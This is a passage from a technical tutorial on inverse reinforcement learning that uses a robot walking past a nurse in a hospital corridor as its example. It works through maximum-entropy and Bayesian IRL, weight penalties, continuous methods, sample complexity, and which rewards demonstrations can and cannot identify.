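∂L/∂wᵢ = f̄ᵢ − Σ P(ζ) fᵢ(ζ)

which is the demonstrated feature count minus the expected one. If people spend less time near others than the current weights predict, the weight on closeness goes down. (Deep IRL uses the same difference to train a neural network.) The matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which makes L concave. It has no false peaks where an optimiser could get stuck. At the top the gradient is zero, so the counts match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

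#### The three paths

With both weights at zero, each path has a probability of one third. The expected counts are 11.33 metres of length and 1.33 metres near the nurse, compared with 11 and 1.3 in the recordings. The first gradient is therefore about (−0.33, −0.03), and judging by this gradient alone, closeness to the nurse hardly seems to matter.

A step of size 1 along this gradient sets the weights to −0.33 and −0.03, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 46, 35 and 19 percent. The penalty on length has made A too likely, and A passes close to the nurse, so the expected distance travelled near the nurse rises to 1.73 metres. The next gradient is (0.09, −0.43), so the next step mainly lowers the weight on closeness.

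For this example, the end point doesn't need an optimiser. Three paths have only two free probabilities, so two weights can fit them exactly. B was 3.5 times as popular as A, and C was half as popular as A:

w₁ − 2w₂ = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253

3w₁ − 3w₂ = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693

The solution is w₁ ≈ −1.71 and w₂ ≈ −1.48. A metre near the nurse is worth 1.48/1.71, or about 0.87 metres of detour.

This figure is much more precise than the range of 0.5 to 2. The added precision comes entirely from the three people who didn't take B and the assumption that the exponential formula describes how they made that choice. If one of the two people on A had taken C instead, the figure would be 1.16. If all ten had taken B, there would be no finite answer, because larger weights would always fit slightly better.

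#### Why arrival gets no weight

All three paths end at the same door, so a bonus for arriving adds the same amount to each and cancels out of P(ζ). The bonus's demonstrated and expected counts are always equal, so its gradient is always zero and its weight stays at its initial value. The same is true of an undiscounted progress term, which is a case of potential shaping (covered in general in the next section).

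Ziebart and colleagues treat the destination as given. They fitted one set of weights to the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, modeling each trip as a separate decision problem in which penalties stopped at that trip's destination. This kind of fit estimates how people trade off features of the route, but it cannot estimate how much they want to arrive. Estimating that would require recordings that include people who gave up, turned back or chose a different destination because the way was too crowded.

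The taxi study also measured how much the method improves route prediction. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles, and the reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the most likely path under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the path the driver took. The figure was 77.7 percent for a softmax model of single actions, 75.3 percent for maximum margin planning, and 72.4 percent for a model that took the fastest route. The differences are statistically significant, but most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the weights at all.

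#### Summing over all paths

Z(w) is easy to compute for three paths. A robot with five possible commands at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. For each state s, they keep one number, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of continuing from there:

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′)

The probability of choosing action a is its share of Z(s). A second pass runs forward from the start, uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, and multiplies the visits by the features to get the expected feature counts. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially, but it still becomes impractical when the state includes the positions and velocities of several people.

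The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, it multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the path's transitions, assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A path on which the nurse steps aside then gets extra probability, as though the walker had chosen the nurse's movements. This matters little for taxis on a road map, but it could matter a great deal in a corridor. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, makes each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

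### Bayesian IRL

Another way to deal with many possible rewards is to keep them all and give each a probability. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the *prior*, which describes what the researcher believes about the reward R before seeing any data. The other factor, the likelihood, needs a model of the demonstrator. Theirs is a softmax over action values:

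P(a | s) = exp(α Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s,b))

Q\*(s,a) is the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts randomly, and as α grows their actions become nearly perfect. Since α multiplies the reward, researchers can't tell from the data whether a demonstrator is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones, so they usually fix α in advance.

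If the three corridor paths separate at the first step, this softmax model with α = 1 and no discounting gives the same probabilities as maximum entropy. The two models differ if A and B share their first step and separate later. When all three paths have equal rewards, maximum entropy gives each a probability of one third. The softmax gives each of the two first steps a half, so C gets 50 percent and A and B get 25 percent each. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the softmax, because a path's probability depends on how many other paths branch off from it. If a lobby has many ways round a person on the left and only one on the right, a crowd that spread evenly over all of them would seem, under the softmax, to prefer the left. But the softmax may better describe someone who first chooses left or right and works out the rest later.

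Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the researcher has no information, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have rewards near zero. For tasks with a goal, they propose a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range, since most states should have low rewards and a few should have high ones. They draw samples from the posterior with a random walk over rewards. They keep track of the best policy for the current reward and plan again only when a step makes that policy suboptimal.

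#### The average reward or the most probable one

A robot eventually needs a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward over the posterior minimises the expected loss. In 2011, Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argued for using the most probable reward instead (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). In their example with five states in a row, the demonstrations contain the right action for every state and the priors are centred on the true reward, yet the average reward leads to a wrong action in one state. This happens because the average includes many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations, and their combined effect shifts it enough to change the action.

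Choi and Kim also compared priors in simulated grids, where they knew the true weights. These are the results of their MAP method in the smallest and largest grid problems:

| Problem | Prior | Error in the weights | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 weights | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| 36 weights | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 weights | Uniform | 18.21 | 2.17 |
| 1,024 weights | Gaussian | 3.17 | 0.87 |

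In the smaller problem, the Gaussian prior reduced the error in the weights by four fifths but made no real difference to the robot's performance. The demonstrations were enough for good behaviour, but most of the accuracy of the weights came from the prior. Choi and Kim had drawn the true weights from that same prior, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real pedestrians.

They also tried a car race in which the driver had a weight of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for high speed. The prior on the goal weight was centred on 1 and the other priors on 0. The MAP estimate gave exactly 1.00 for the goal, but since the prior already pointed there, this is weak evidence that the demonstrations determined it. The estimate for high speed was 0.29, nearly three times too large. The car took 24.8 steps to reach the goal, against the driver's 20.4, because it was too keen on going fast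 to take the quickest way there. (With the average reward it took 33.0.)

#### Correcting the wheelchair's equations

Kim and Pineau used the MAP method to estimate the wheelchair's twelve weights. Their Q\* is a total cost, but the softmax in their paper has exp(Q\*), which would make the most expensive action the most likely. The correct form for costs is

P(a | s) = exp(−Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(−Q\*(s,b))

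The two cells from the previous section, with costs of −1.0 and 0.8, show the difference. If these were the only options and their costs included all future costs, the corrected formula would give the lower-cost cell a probability of 86 percent, while the printed formula would give it 14 percent.

A second sign is wrong in the penalty on the size of the weights. The paper maximises L(w) + λ‖w‖₁, where L is the log-likelihood and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This would favour larger weights. It should be

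maximise L(w) − λ‖w‖₁

Converting the costs to rewards removes the minus signs from the softmax but leaves this one. The published weights make sense as costs (a crowded cell has a higher cost than an empty one) and include several zeros, so the mistakes are probably only in the printed equations.

The problem is not convex in general, although Kim and Pineau describe it as convex, which would mean that any optimiser will find the best answer. Q\* changes slope wherever the best policy changes, and the likelihood can have several peaks. Choi and Kim acknowledge that their gradient method may stop at a local peak that isn't the highest.

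### Penalties on large weights

With few demonstrations, an unpenalised fit will follow chance patterns in the data. Penalising large weights counteracts this. An L1 penalty subtracts λΣ|wᵢ| from the average log-likelihood, and an L2 penalty subtracts (λ/2)Σwᵢ². These correspond to Laplace and Gaussian priors, respectively, both centred on zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's original 2000 method for a fully known optimal policy amounts to a MAP estimate with a Laplace prior.

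Applied to the maximum-entropy fit of the three paths, the penalties have these effects:

| Penalty | Weight per metre of length | Weight per metre near the nurse | Detour worth one metre near the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.71 | −1.48 | 0.87 m |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | −0.91 | −0.77 | 0.85 m |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | −0.78 | −0.65 | 0.83 m |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 m |

The small penalties roughly halve both weights but leave the trade-off almost unchanged. With the larger L1 penalty, the reward function no longer penalizes the robot for being near the nurse.

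An L1 penalty lets the expected feature counts differ from the demonstrated ones by up to λ. At λ = 0.1, the fitted model's paths average 11.1 metres in length, with 1.4 metres near the nurse, each exactly 0.1 metres above the demonstrated average. A feature's weight stays at zero if the model already matches its demonstrated count to within λ without it. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this is the right penalty when the demonstrated averages are themselves uncertain, with the amount of uncertainty determining λ. Ten walks give the average distance walked near the nurse only to within about 0.28 metres (one standard error), so a λ of 0.2 seems reasonable.

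A weight can therefore be zero because there were too few recordings to justify another value. This may also explain the zero weights Kim and Pineau found for speed, since they estimated twelve weights from 17 recordings of one to three minutes each.

L2 penalties rarely produce exact zeros, but a heavy one distorts the trade-off too. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the first gradient, (−0.33, −0.03), and a metre near the nurse counts only as much as a tenth of a metre of detour. Both penalties also depend on units. If length were in centimetres, its weight would be −0.017 and would barely be penalised, while the weight on closeness, still in metres, would be penalised in full. This is a good reason to put features on a common scale before fitting. Researchers usually choose the λ that best predicts recordings left out of the fit.

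### Continuous motion

A real robot can choose any speed and steering angle, so it has infinitely many possible paths, and a grid fine enough to represent them soon becomes too large. There are two common ways around this problem.

#### A finite set of candidates

The simplest is to generate a limited number of plausible paths for each situation and pretend that people chose among them:

P(ζₖ) = exp(w·f(ζₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·f(ζⱼ)), with j running over the candidates

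The rest of the maximum entropy method stays the same, including the gradient and the concavity of the objective. Ziebart and colleagues already did this with their taxi data, comparing the drivers' routes only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. That made the fit much faster and excluded most circular routes from the sum.

The choice of candidates affects the weights. Suppose that the software generates path A twice, as two nearly identical curves. The fit then divides A's 20 percent between the two curves, and both feature weights become −1.95. A metre near the nurse now counts as much as 1.00 metres of detour, up from 0.87, even though people's behaviour hasn't changed. If the probability of generating each candidate is known, the software can correct for this by counting candidates less in the parts of the corridor that it sampled more densely. Leaving out a path can be worse.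 Without C, the data show only that people preferred B to A by 7 to 2, and infinitely many pairs of weights fit that ratio.

*Imitation Learning* describes a related approach that estimates the expected counts by averaging over sample paths drawn from the policy for the current weights. The samples have to include the less likely paths in the right proportions. If a planner always returned B, the counts would be 11 and 1, and adjusting the weights could not raise the 1 to 1.3.

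#### Assuming the demonstration is locally optimal

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, don't generate alternatives at all. They look at how the total reward would change if the demonstrator had moved slightly differently. Let u be the demonstrated sequence of actions, g the gradient of the total reward at u, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Replacing the reward near u with its second-order approximation turns the sum over all paths into a Gaussian integral with an exact solution:

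log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action variables. (The final formula in the paper omits the minus sign in |−H|, although the derivation has it.) The first term is largest when g is zero, so that no small change would improve the path. The second term is larger when the reward falls off steeply on all sides. The best weights put the demonstration on top of a sharp peak.

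With a single action variable, this fits on a few lines. A person passes the nurse with a clearance of u metres. One feature is −u², which penalises leaving the straight line, and the other is −(1 − u)², which penalises departures from a clearance of 1 metre. The derivative of the reward is −2w₁u + 2w₂(1 − u). If people pass at 0.6 metres on average, the average gradient is zero when w₂ = 1.5w₁. That determines the ratio of the weights, and the spread determines their size. If the clearances have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the weights are 20 and 30. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, they are 5 and 7.5. (One demonstration has no spread, so by itself it would send the weights to infinity.)

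This method suits pedestrians because it only requires their paths to be locally optimal, meaning better than small variations of the same path. Someone may go round a group on the left although the right is shorter, perhaps because they noticed the gap too late, and still pass the group at the distance they prefer. The method learns from that distance and ignores the choice of side, whereas a method that assumes global optimality has to find weights that account for both.

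Levine and Koltun tested this with simulated navigation across a flat area with one attractive region and four unattractive ones. When the demonstrations were only locally optimal, their method converged to the correct policy as they added examples. Maximum-entropy IRL did not converge to it with any number of examples, though it also lost some accuracy because it needed a grid. The results were more mixed when people drove a simulated car. For a driver who went fast but kept plenty of clearance, the learned paths matched the average speed to within 1 km/h but stayed close behind other cars for 7.2 seconds, compared with the driver's 4.5.

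The method requires features that change smoothly, which rules out the wheelchair's high, medium and low bins, since their slope is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it is undefined. It also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the path has a fixed length. If a demonstration was the best of all possible paths, the method does not use that fact.

### How many demonstrations are enough

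For the three paths, the weights after ten walks are −1.71 ± 0.80 and −1.48 ± 0.69, where ± gives one standard error, calculated approximately. The trade-off, 0.87 ± 0.21 metres of detour, is better determined than either weight because the errors in the two weights tend to be in the same direction. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of walks, so halving them takes 40 walks and dividing them by ten takes 1,000.

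This kind of calculation is strictly valid only as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for a finite number of demonstrations, n. With high probability, the error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/√n. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the learned distribution over paths fits the demonstrator's than the best available one does, falls as 1/n. Earlier guarantees for how well the learned reward fits the demonstrator improved only as 1/√n.

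This squared error gives more weight to errors that change behaviour more. If the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model exactly and the outcome of every action is certain, the average squared error is roughly the number of features divided by n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate in that setting.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and both the features and the weights are bounded.
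- Each demonstration has a fixed number of steps and is independent of the others.
- The randomness in the model of the demonstrator has a fixed, known strength, and the effects of actions are known.
- Every change in the weights changes the behaviour that the model predicts.
- There are already enough demonstrations to pass a threshold, which rises when some changes in the weights have very little effect on behaviour.

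The fourth condition fails for recordings from an empty corridor, where the weight on closeness has no effect. The proof extends to such cases, but only for the combinations of weights that do have an effect. The second condition is doubtful for pedestrians, since ten people who walk past the nurse in single file provide closer to one demonstration's worth of information than ten.

Earlier guarantees for recovering the weights also required the demonstrations to cover all the states, but this one doesn't. It holds even when the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, though the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights the features allow, which may not describe what the demonstrator wants. For example, if the walkers were avoiding the nurse's trolley but the features included only the nurse, more recordings would make the nurse's weight more precise without revealing that the walkers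 were avoiding the trolley.

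## Mathematical results on what demonstrations leave undetermined

More recordings make a fitted weight more precise only if they contain information about that weight. Several quite different rewards would fit the recordings even if the robot's features included everything people care about and researchers had watched the corridor long enough to know exactly how often people take each action in each situation.

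### Different rewards, same behaviour

If researchers assume that people always take a best action, the recordings determine very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If people always do the same thing in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others also reproduces their behaviour exactly, though it contains no information about nurses or doors. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best actions unchanged, so the recordings cannot determine the overall size of the weights either.

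The maximum-entropy model gets more information from the same recordings because it also uses how often people take the second-best path. But as in Bayesian IRL, the recordings determine only the product of the weights and α, which measures how consistently people choose. The three-path example assumed α = 1 and found weights of −1.71 per metre of length and −1.48 per metre near the nurse. With α = 2, weights half as large would fit exactly as well. If the fitted weights for a hospital's staff are twice as large as those for its visitors, the staff may care twice as much, or they may choose more consistently because they are less distracted.

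The trade-off of 0.87 metres of detour for each metre near the nurse is the same for every α, and a robot that always takes the best path needs only this trade-off. The size of the weights matters when a designer adds a hand-set term, such as −20 for a collision, to weights learned from people. How large −20 is relative to the learned −1.48 then depends on the assumed value of α.

Rewards can also move from one step to another without changing the best behaviour. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can pick any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. This is potential shaping. Over a path of T steps, the additions sum to

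Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. If Φ is zero at the goal, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every path from that start to the goal. Without discounting, for example, a bonus of 5 for entering the lobby and a charge of 5 for leaving it have no effect on anyone who is just passing through. This works in any building, whatever the transition probabilities.

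Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy π in one known environment, if people choose by the maximum-entropy rule:

r(s,a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v(s) is then the value of being in state s under that reward. In a corridor of 50 cells with five commands, a general reward has 250 numbers, one for each command in each cell. The action probabilities in each cell must add to 1, so the recordings provide only 200 independent numbers, which leaves 50 free, one for each cell.

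The freedom exists because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of what comes next, and choices reveal only the total. Suppose 80 percent of visitors turn left at a fork. With α = 1, left is better by about 1.4 overall. The left corridor may be more pleasant, or it may be less pleasant but lead somewhere better.

A weighted sum of a few features is much less flexible than a table of 250 numbers, so using one removes most of this freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that changing the weights has no effect on the distribution over paths if and only if the reward it adds is potential shaping (or applies only to situations that never occur). They also prove that the combinations of weights that demonstrations leave undetermined are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher can look for them before fitting anything. If the outcome of every action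 is certain, a combination is undetermined when it adds the same total reward to every path from the same start.

### Why the progress weight cancels

Progress per step fails this test. In the three-path example, the door is 10 metres from the start, so every completed path has a total progress of 10. The table shows the fitted reward with progress added at three different weights.

| Path | Total progress (m) | Reward, progress weight 0 | Reward, progress weight 2 | Reward, progress weight −2 | Probability in all three cases |
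|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight past | 10 | −21.6 | −1.6 | −41.6 | 20% |
| B, a small detour | 10 | −20.3 | −0.3 | −40.3 | 70% |
| C, a wide detour | 10 | −22.3 | −2.3 | −42.3 | 10% |

Even a reward function that penalizes every step towards the door fits the demonstrations perfectly. The progress weight is therefore no evidence of how keen people were to arrive, whether it stays at its initial value or a penalty on large weights sets it to zero. Recording people from many different starting points doesn't help, because the model compares each path only with others from the same start.

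Discounting makes the cancellation inexact. If d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it, then

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

The first bracket is potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the distance. The remaining term is a small penalty on the distance still to go. For γ = 0.95, a progress weight of 4 acts like a penalty of 0.2 per metre of remaining distance at each step. Recordings can determine this weight in principle, but its effect on the choice of path is much weaker than one would expect from a weight of 4.

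#### Short windows and unfinished trips

Researchers often cut recordings into windows of a few seconds. Paths within a window end at different distances from the goal, so their total progress differs and researchers can estimate the weight on progress. Cutting the recordings this way also changes what that weight means.

Suppose people's true reward is −1.71 per metre walked, and the door is 10 metres away in a straight line. During one window, a person could walk 5 metres, or pause and walk only 2. Both trips total 10 metres, so under this reward people are equally likely to do either. But within the window, the reward is −8.6 for walking and −3.4 for pausing. The fit can explain why people walk as often as they pause only with a progress weight of 1.71, which exactly cancels the penalty on length, even though the true reward has no progress term. The fitted weight represents the penalty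 on the metres still to be walked, and it would be different if the rest of the corridor were crowded.

A robot that plans only a few seconds ahead needs a weight on progress toward its goal. If it used weights fitted to complete trips, with the progress weight left at zero, the length penalty alone would make it stand still.

Unfinished trips can also show how much crowding it takes to outweigh arriving. If some people see a crowd and go back to where they started, their total progress is 0 instead of 10. A progress weight of 1 and an arrival bonus of 10 still can't be told apart, since both add 10 to a completed trip and nothing to one that ends back at the start. Telling them apart would require some people to stop partway. A person who walks out of the camera's view also leaves an unfinished path, and a fit that treats this as a decision to stop there will underestimate how much people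 want to arrive.

### Redundant bins

The cost weights that Kim and Pineau published for their wheelchair contain a similar ambiguity. If every cell has exactly one density bin and one direction bin, adding 1 to all the density weights and subtracting 1 from all the direction weights changes nothing:

| Weights | Low bin | Medium bin | High bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, published | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
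| Density, plus 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Direction, published | −2.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Direction, minus 1 | −3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With the new weights, the crowded cell that people are leaving still has a cost of −1.0 (2.0 − 3.3 + 0.3), and the nearly empty cell that someone is about to enter still has a cost of 0.8 (−0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3). The costs of all other combinations of bins are also unchanged. But the weight for medium density has gone from −0.5 to 0.5, so a reader who looked only at its sign would conclude from the old weights that the driver liked moderately crowded cells and from the new weights that the driver avoided them.

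Only the differences between weights within a group are meaningful, so the twelve weights contain eight usable numbers. The clearest way to publish them is to set the weight of one bin in each group to zero. With the low bin as the baseline, medium and high density have penalties of 0.7 and 2.2, and medium and high risk from direction have penalties of 3.5 and 4.0. This shows that the driver treated someone heading for a cell from two cells away as nearly as bad as someone right next to it.

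The condition that exactly one bin applies may not hold. Kim and Pineau define low risk as people moving out of a cell, so it is unclear which bin, if any, an empty cell with nobody approaching belongs to. If such a cell has no direction bin, "none" acts as a fourth bin with a weight of zero, and the direction weights do have a meaning relative to it.

There is a small hint that something like this happened. Adding 0.5 to the density weights and subtracting 0.5 from the direction weights would reduce the sum of their absolute values from 7.9 to 6.9. If the shifted weights gave every cell the same cost as the published ones, a fit that penalises this sum should have favoured the shifted weights. However, the optimiser may have stopped early, or the published "typical" weights may be a rounded average of several fits.

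### Features that hardly vary

Kim and Pineau attribute their zero weights for speed to people in a crowd walking at similar speeds, and the test for undetermined weights supports this explanation. If nearly every cell falls into the same speed bin, every path has nearly the same speed count. Any weight then fits about equally well, so the L1 penalty sets it to zero.

A driver who didn't care about people's speed would produce the same zeros. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check how much the feature varied among the paths the driver could have taken, including those the driver rejected. A zero is evidence that the driver didn't care only if the driver often had a choice between fast-moving and slow-moving people and showed no preference.

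A feature's weight can still be estimated when the feature varies only slightly among the available paths, but this takes more demonstrations. For a feature unrelated to the others, the error in its weight is roughly 1/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's count among the available paths and n is the number of demonstrations. A feature that varies a tenth as much therefore needs a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

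Demonstrations also can't separate the weights on two features that always vary together, even if each varies a lot. The wheelchair ran at a constant speed in both training and testing, so a weight on travel time would have been impossible to separate from a weight on distance travelled. If people always slow down in dense crowds, the weights on density and speed are nearly as hard to separate. More recordings from the same hallway won't fix this, but a few from a place where people move quickly through a dense crowd might.

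### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues also prove a positive result for two people who have the same reward but different discount factors, or who act in environments with different transitions. The formula for all rewards that fit applies to each person, with separate unknown values v. Because the reward is the same, setting the two formulas equal eliminates it and leaves one equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. The corridor of 50 cells and five commands gives 250 equations for 100 unknowns.

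The two environments are "value-distinguishing" if, when the two sets of observed behaviour are identical, the equations can hold only if at least one of the value functions is constant. With value-distinguishing environments, either the reward is determined up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both people. The second outcome is also useful, because it shows that the two people didn't share a reward.

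The fork in the corridor makes this concrete. Let x be how much better the left corridor is in itself, and y how much better the place it leads to is, with the trip ending there. Suppose 80 percent of unhurried visitors, with a discount factor of 0.9, turn left, against 65 percent of hurried ones, with a discount factor of 0.5. With α = 1, these percentages correspond to

x + 0.9y ≈ 1.4

x + 0.5y ≈ 0.6

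so y ≈ 2 and x ≈ −0.4. The left corridor is slightly unpleasant but leads somewhere better. The unhurried visitors alone would have been equally consistent with a pleasant corridor that leads nowhere special (x = 1.4 and y = 0).

The closer the two groups' discount factors are, the more people it takes to tell their behavior apart. If the second group had a discount factor of 0.88, it would turn left only about 0.6 percentage points less often than the first. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 30,000 people in each group. More generally, Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed frequencies don't cause large errors in the reward.

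The theorem also assumes that researchers know α, both discount factors, all the transition probabilities, and the action probabilities in every state. Nobody can determine a pedestrian's discount factor from a recording, so I expect changes to the environment to be more useful in practice than differences in patience.

 

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test combines the transitions and discount factors of both environments in one matrix, with a block of rows for each action. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

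For a weighted sum of d features, the feature values go into the matrix as extra columns. If the features can't add up to a constant reward, the required rank is 2|S| + d, and the weights are then determined exactly. If they can, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and the reward is determined only up to an added constant. The features must not be redundant, so Kim and Pineau's bins would fail this condition until the surplus ones were removed. The test needs no demonstrations, so a team can run it on a planned experiment before recruiting anyone.

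Demonstrations that can't determine a general reward can sometimes determine one limited to a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, by checking whether a matrix had the rank required to identify the reward. For a general reward, the required rank was 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. With three known features, the required rank was 803, and the corresponding matrix reached it.

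The general reward failed there because the firm's productivity changes regardless of what the firm does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state evolves independently of everything else, no number of experts can determine a general reward. This matters for robots because a nurse who keeps walking regardless of who is coming is such a part. Suppose people dislike making a nurse stop. If the nurse in the recordings stops only to read charts, the walkers don't affect how often the nurse stops, so their choices can't reveal the dislike. A robot that startles nurses into stopping would need a reward that includes this dislike.

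#### What a robot team could vary

The simplest change is to where actions lead. A team could close a door so that the left corridor no longer ends at the cafeteria, or move the beds so that stepping left gets someone stuck behind a trolley. In a simulated grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray with different probabilities (noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4). They also recovered it in that grid when only the discount factor changed.

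The same people can take part in both settings. Rolland and colleagues note that one expert in a changing environment is enough, as long as the reward stays the same and the expert adapts to each change. A visitor who still heads left out of habit after the door has closed would violate the second condition.

Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can also be enough to identify the reward if people face a deadline of a fixed number of steps, their reward doesn't change over time, and researchers know the reward at the end. If each action has a certain outcome, it is enough that a person can stand still at the start and has at least one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. But researchers have to observe how choices change as time runs out, and a person with two minutes left to catch a train may stop caring about politeness altogether, which would violate the assumption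 that the reward doesn't change.

When transition probabilities are estimated from data, tiny errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another unit of rank. With five actions and discount factors of at most 0.95, this value must be more than about three times the error in the transition matrices.

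### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the robot works in the same place with the same transitions, it usually doesn't matter which of the maximum-entropy rewards it has, because they differ only in ways that leave the best behaviour there unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that changing where trips start is also safe.

Requiring the same transitions is stricter than requiring the same corridor, because transitions also depend on how the robot moves and how people react to it. In Kim and Pineau's study, the expert drove the robotic wheelchair, so the demonstrations and the robot's own runs had the same mechanics. When a robot learns from recordings of pedestrians, it turns and brakes differently than they do, and people may react to it differently.

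Suppose that walking towards a nurse has a reward of −1 if the nurse steps aside and −11 if the nurse doesn't, and that nurses step aside for other people 90 percent of the time. The average reward is then −2, so a reward of −2 in both cases would explain the walkers' behaviour equally well. But if nurses step aside for a robot only half the time, the first reward function averages −6, while the second still averages −2. A robot using the second would walk up to nurses much too readily. To tell the two apart, the team would need recordings in which nurses step aside at different rates.

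A reward doesn't always have to be fully identified to work in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed experts works there if and only if observing another expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of consistent rewards further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward remained undetermined with any number of experts, because the agent can't influence the wind. But after four experts in different winds, further experts gave no more information about the reward, and the recovered reward produced the right behaviour in a new wind.

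The undiscounted progress weight is harmless for the same reason, as long as the robot plans whole trips. It cancels in every building, so it can't be learned from demonstrations and has no effect on the robot's behavior.

The constant that remains undetermined can change the robot's behavior when a task ends. In Cao and colleagues' setting, the process never ends, so adding 2 to the reward at every step raises every policy's total by the same amount. A delivery trip, however, ends at the door. If the true reward is −1 per step until arrival and 0 afterwards, adding 2 gives 1 per step before arrival and 2 per step afterwards. Software that stops counting at the door leaves out the reward after arrival, and the robot then does best by never arriving.

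### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

The results so far assume that people choose in the way the model describes. Skalse and Abate ask what happens with unlimited data when people choose differently. They consider whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The table gives the conditions under which each model still meets each standard.

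| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | Only if that is exactly true and they use every best action | Not guaranteed even if true |
| Softmax over action values | If people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | If only α is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | If α is wrong, and in some other cases with no simple description | If only α is wrong |

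Judged by the first standard, the softmax model tolerates quite a lot of error in the demonstrations. Visitors who look at their phones and take the best step only 40 percent of the time do no harm if they take each alternative less often. A habit of keeping right does harm wherever left would have been better, because the most common action there is not the best one.

A wrong α only rescales the reward, but Skalse and Abate prove that with a wrong discount factor, nearly every plausible model loses even the weaker guarantee. This happens because of potential shaping. A fit that assumes a discount factor γ₁ may add γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any Φ. If the true factor is γ₂, this leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). With factors of 0.95 and 0.90 and a Φ of 100 in the lobby, the robot would get a bonus of 5 for each step it entered or stayed in the lobby. Wrong transition probabilities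 also break the guarantee.

These results require the best policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expect nearly correct assumptions to lead to similar behaviour, though they don't prove it there. Restricting the reward to certain features can also rule out the harmful cases. For example, the reward can't include a bonus for the lobby if no combination of the robot's features can produce one.

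Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation of how people choose and what they want always admits degenerate solutions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this proof, along with experiments in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

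### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

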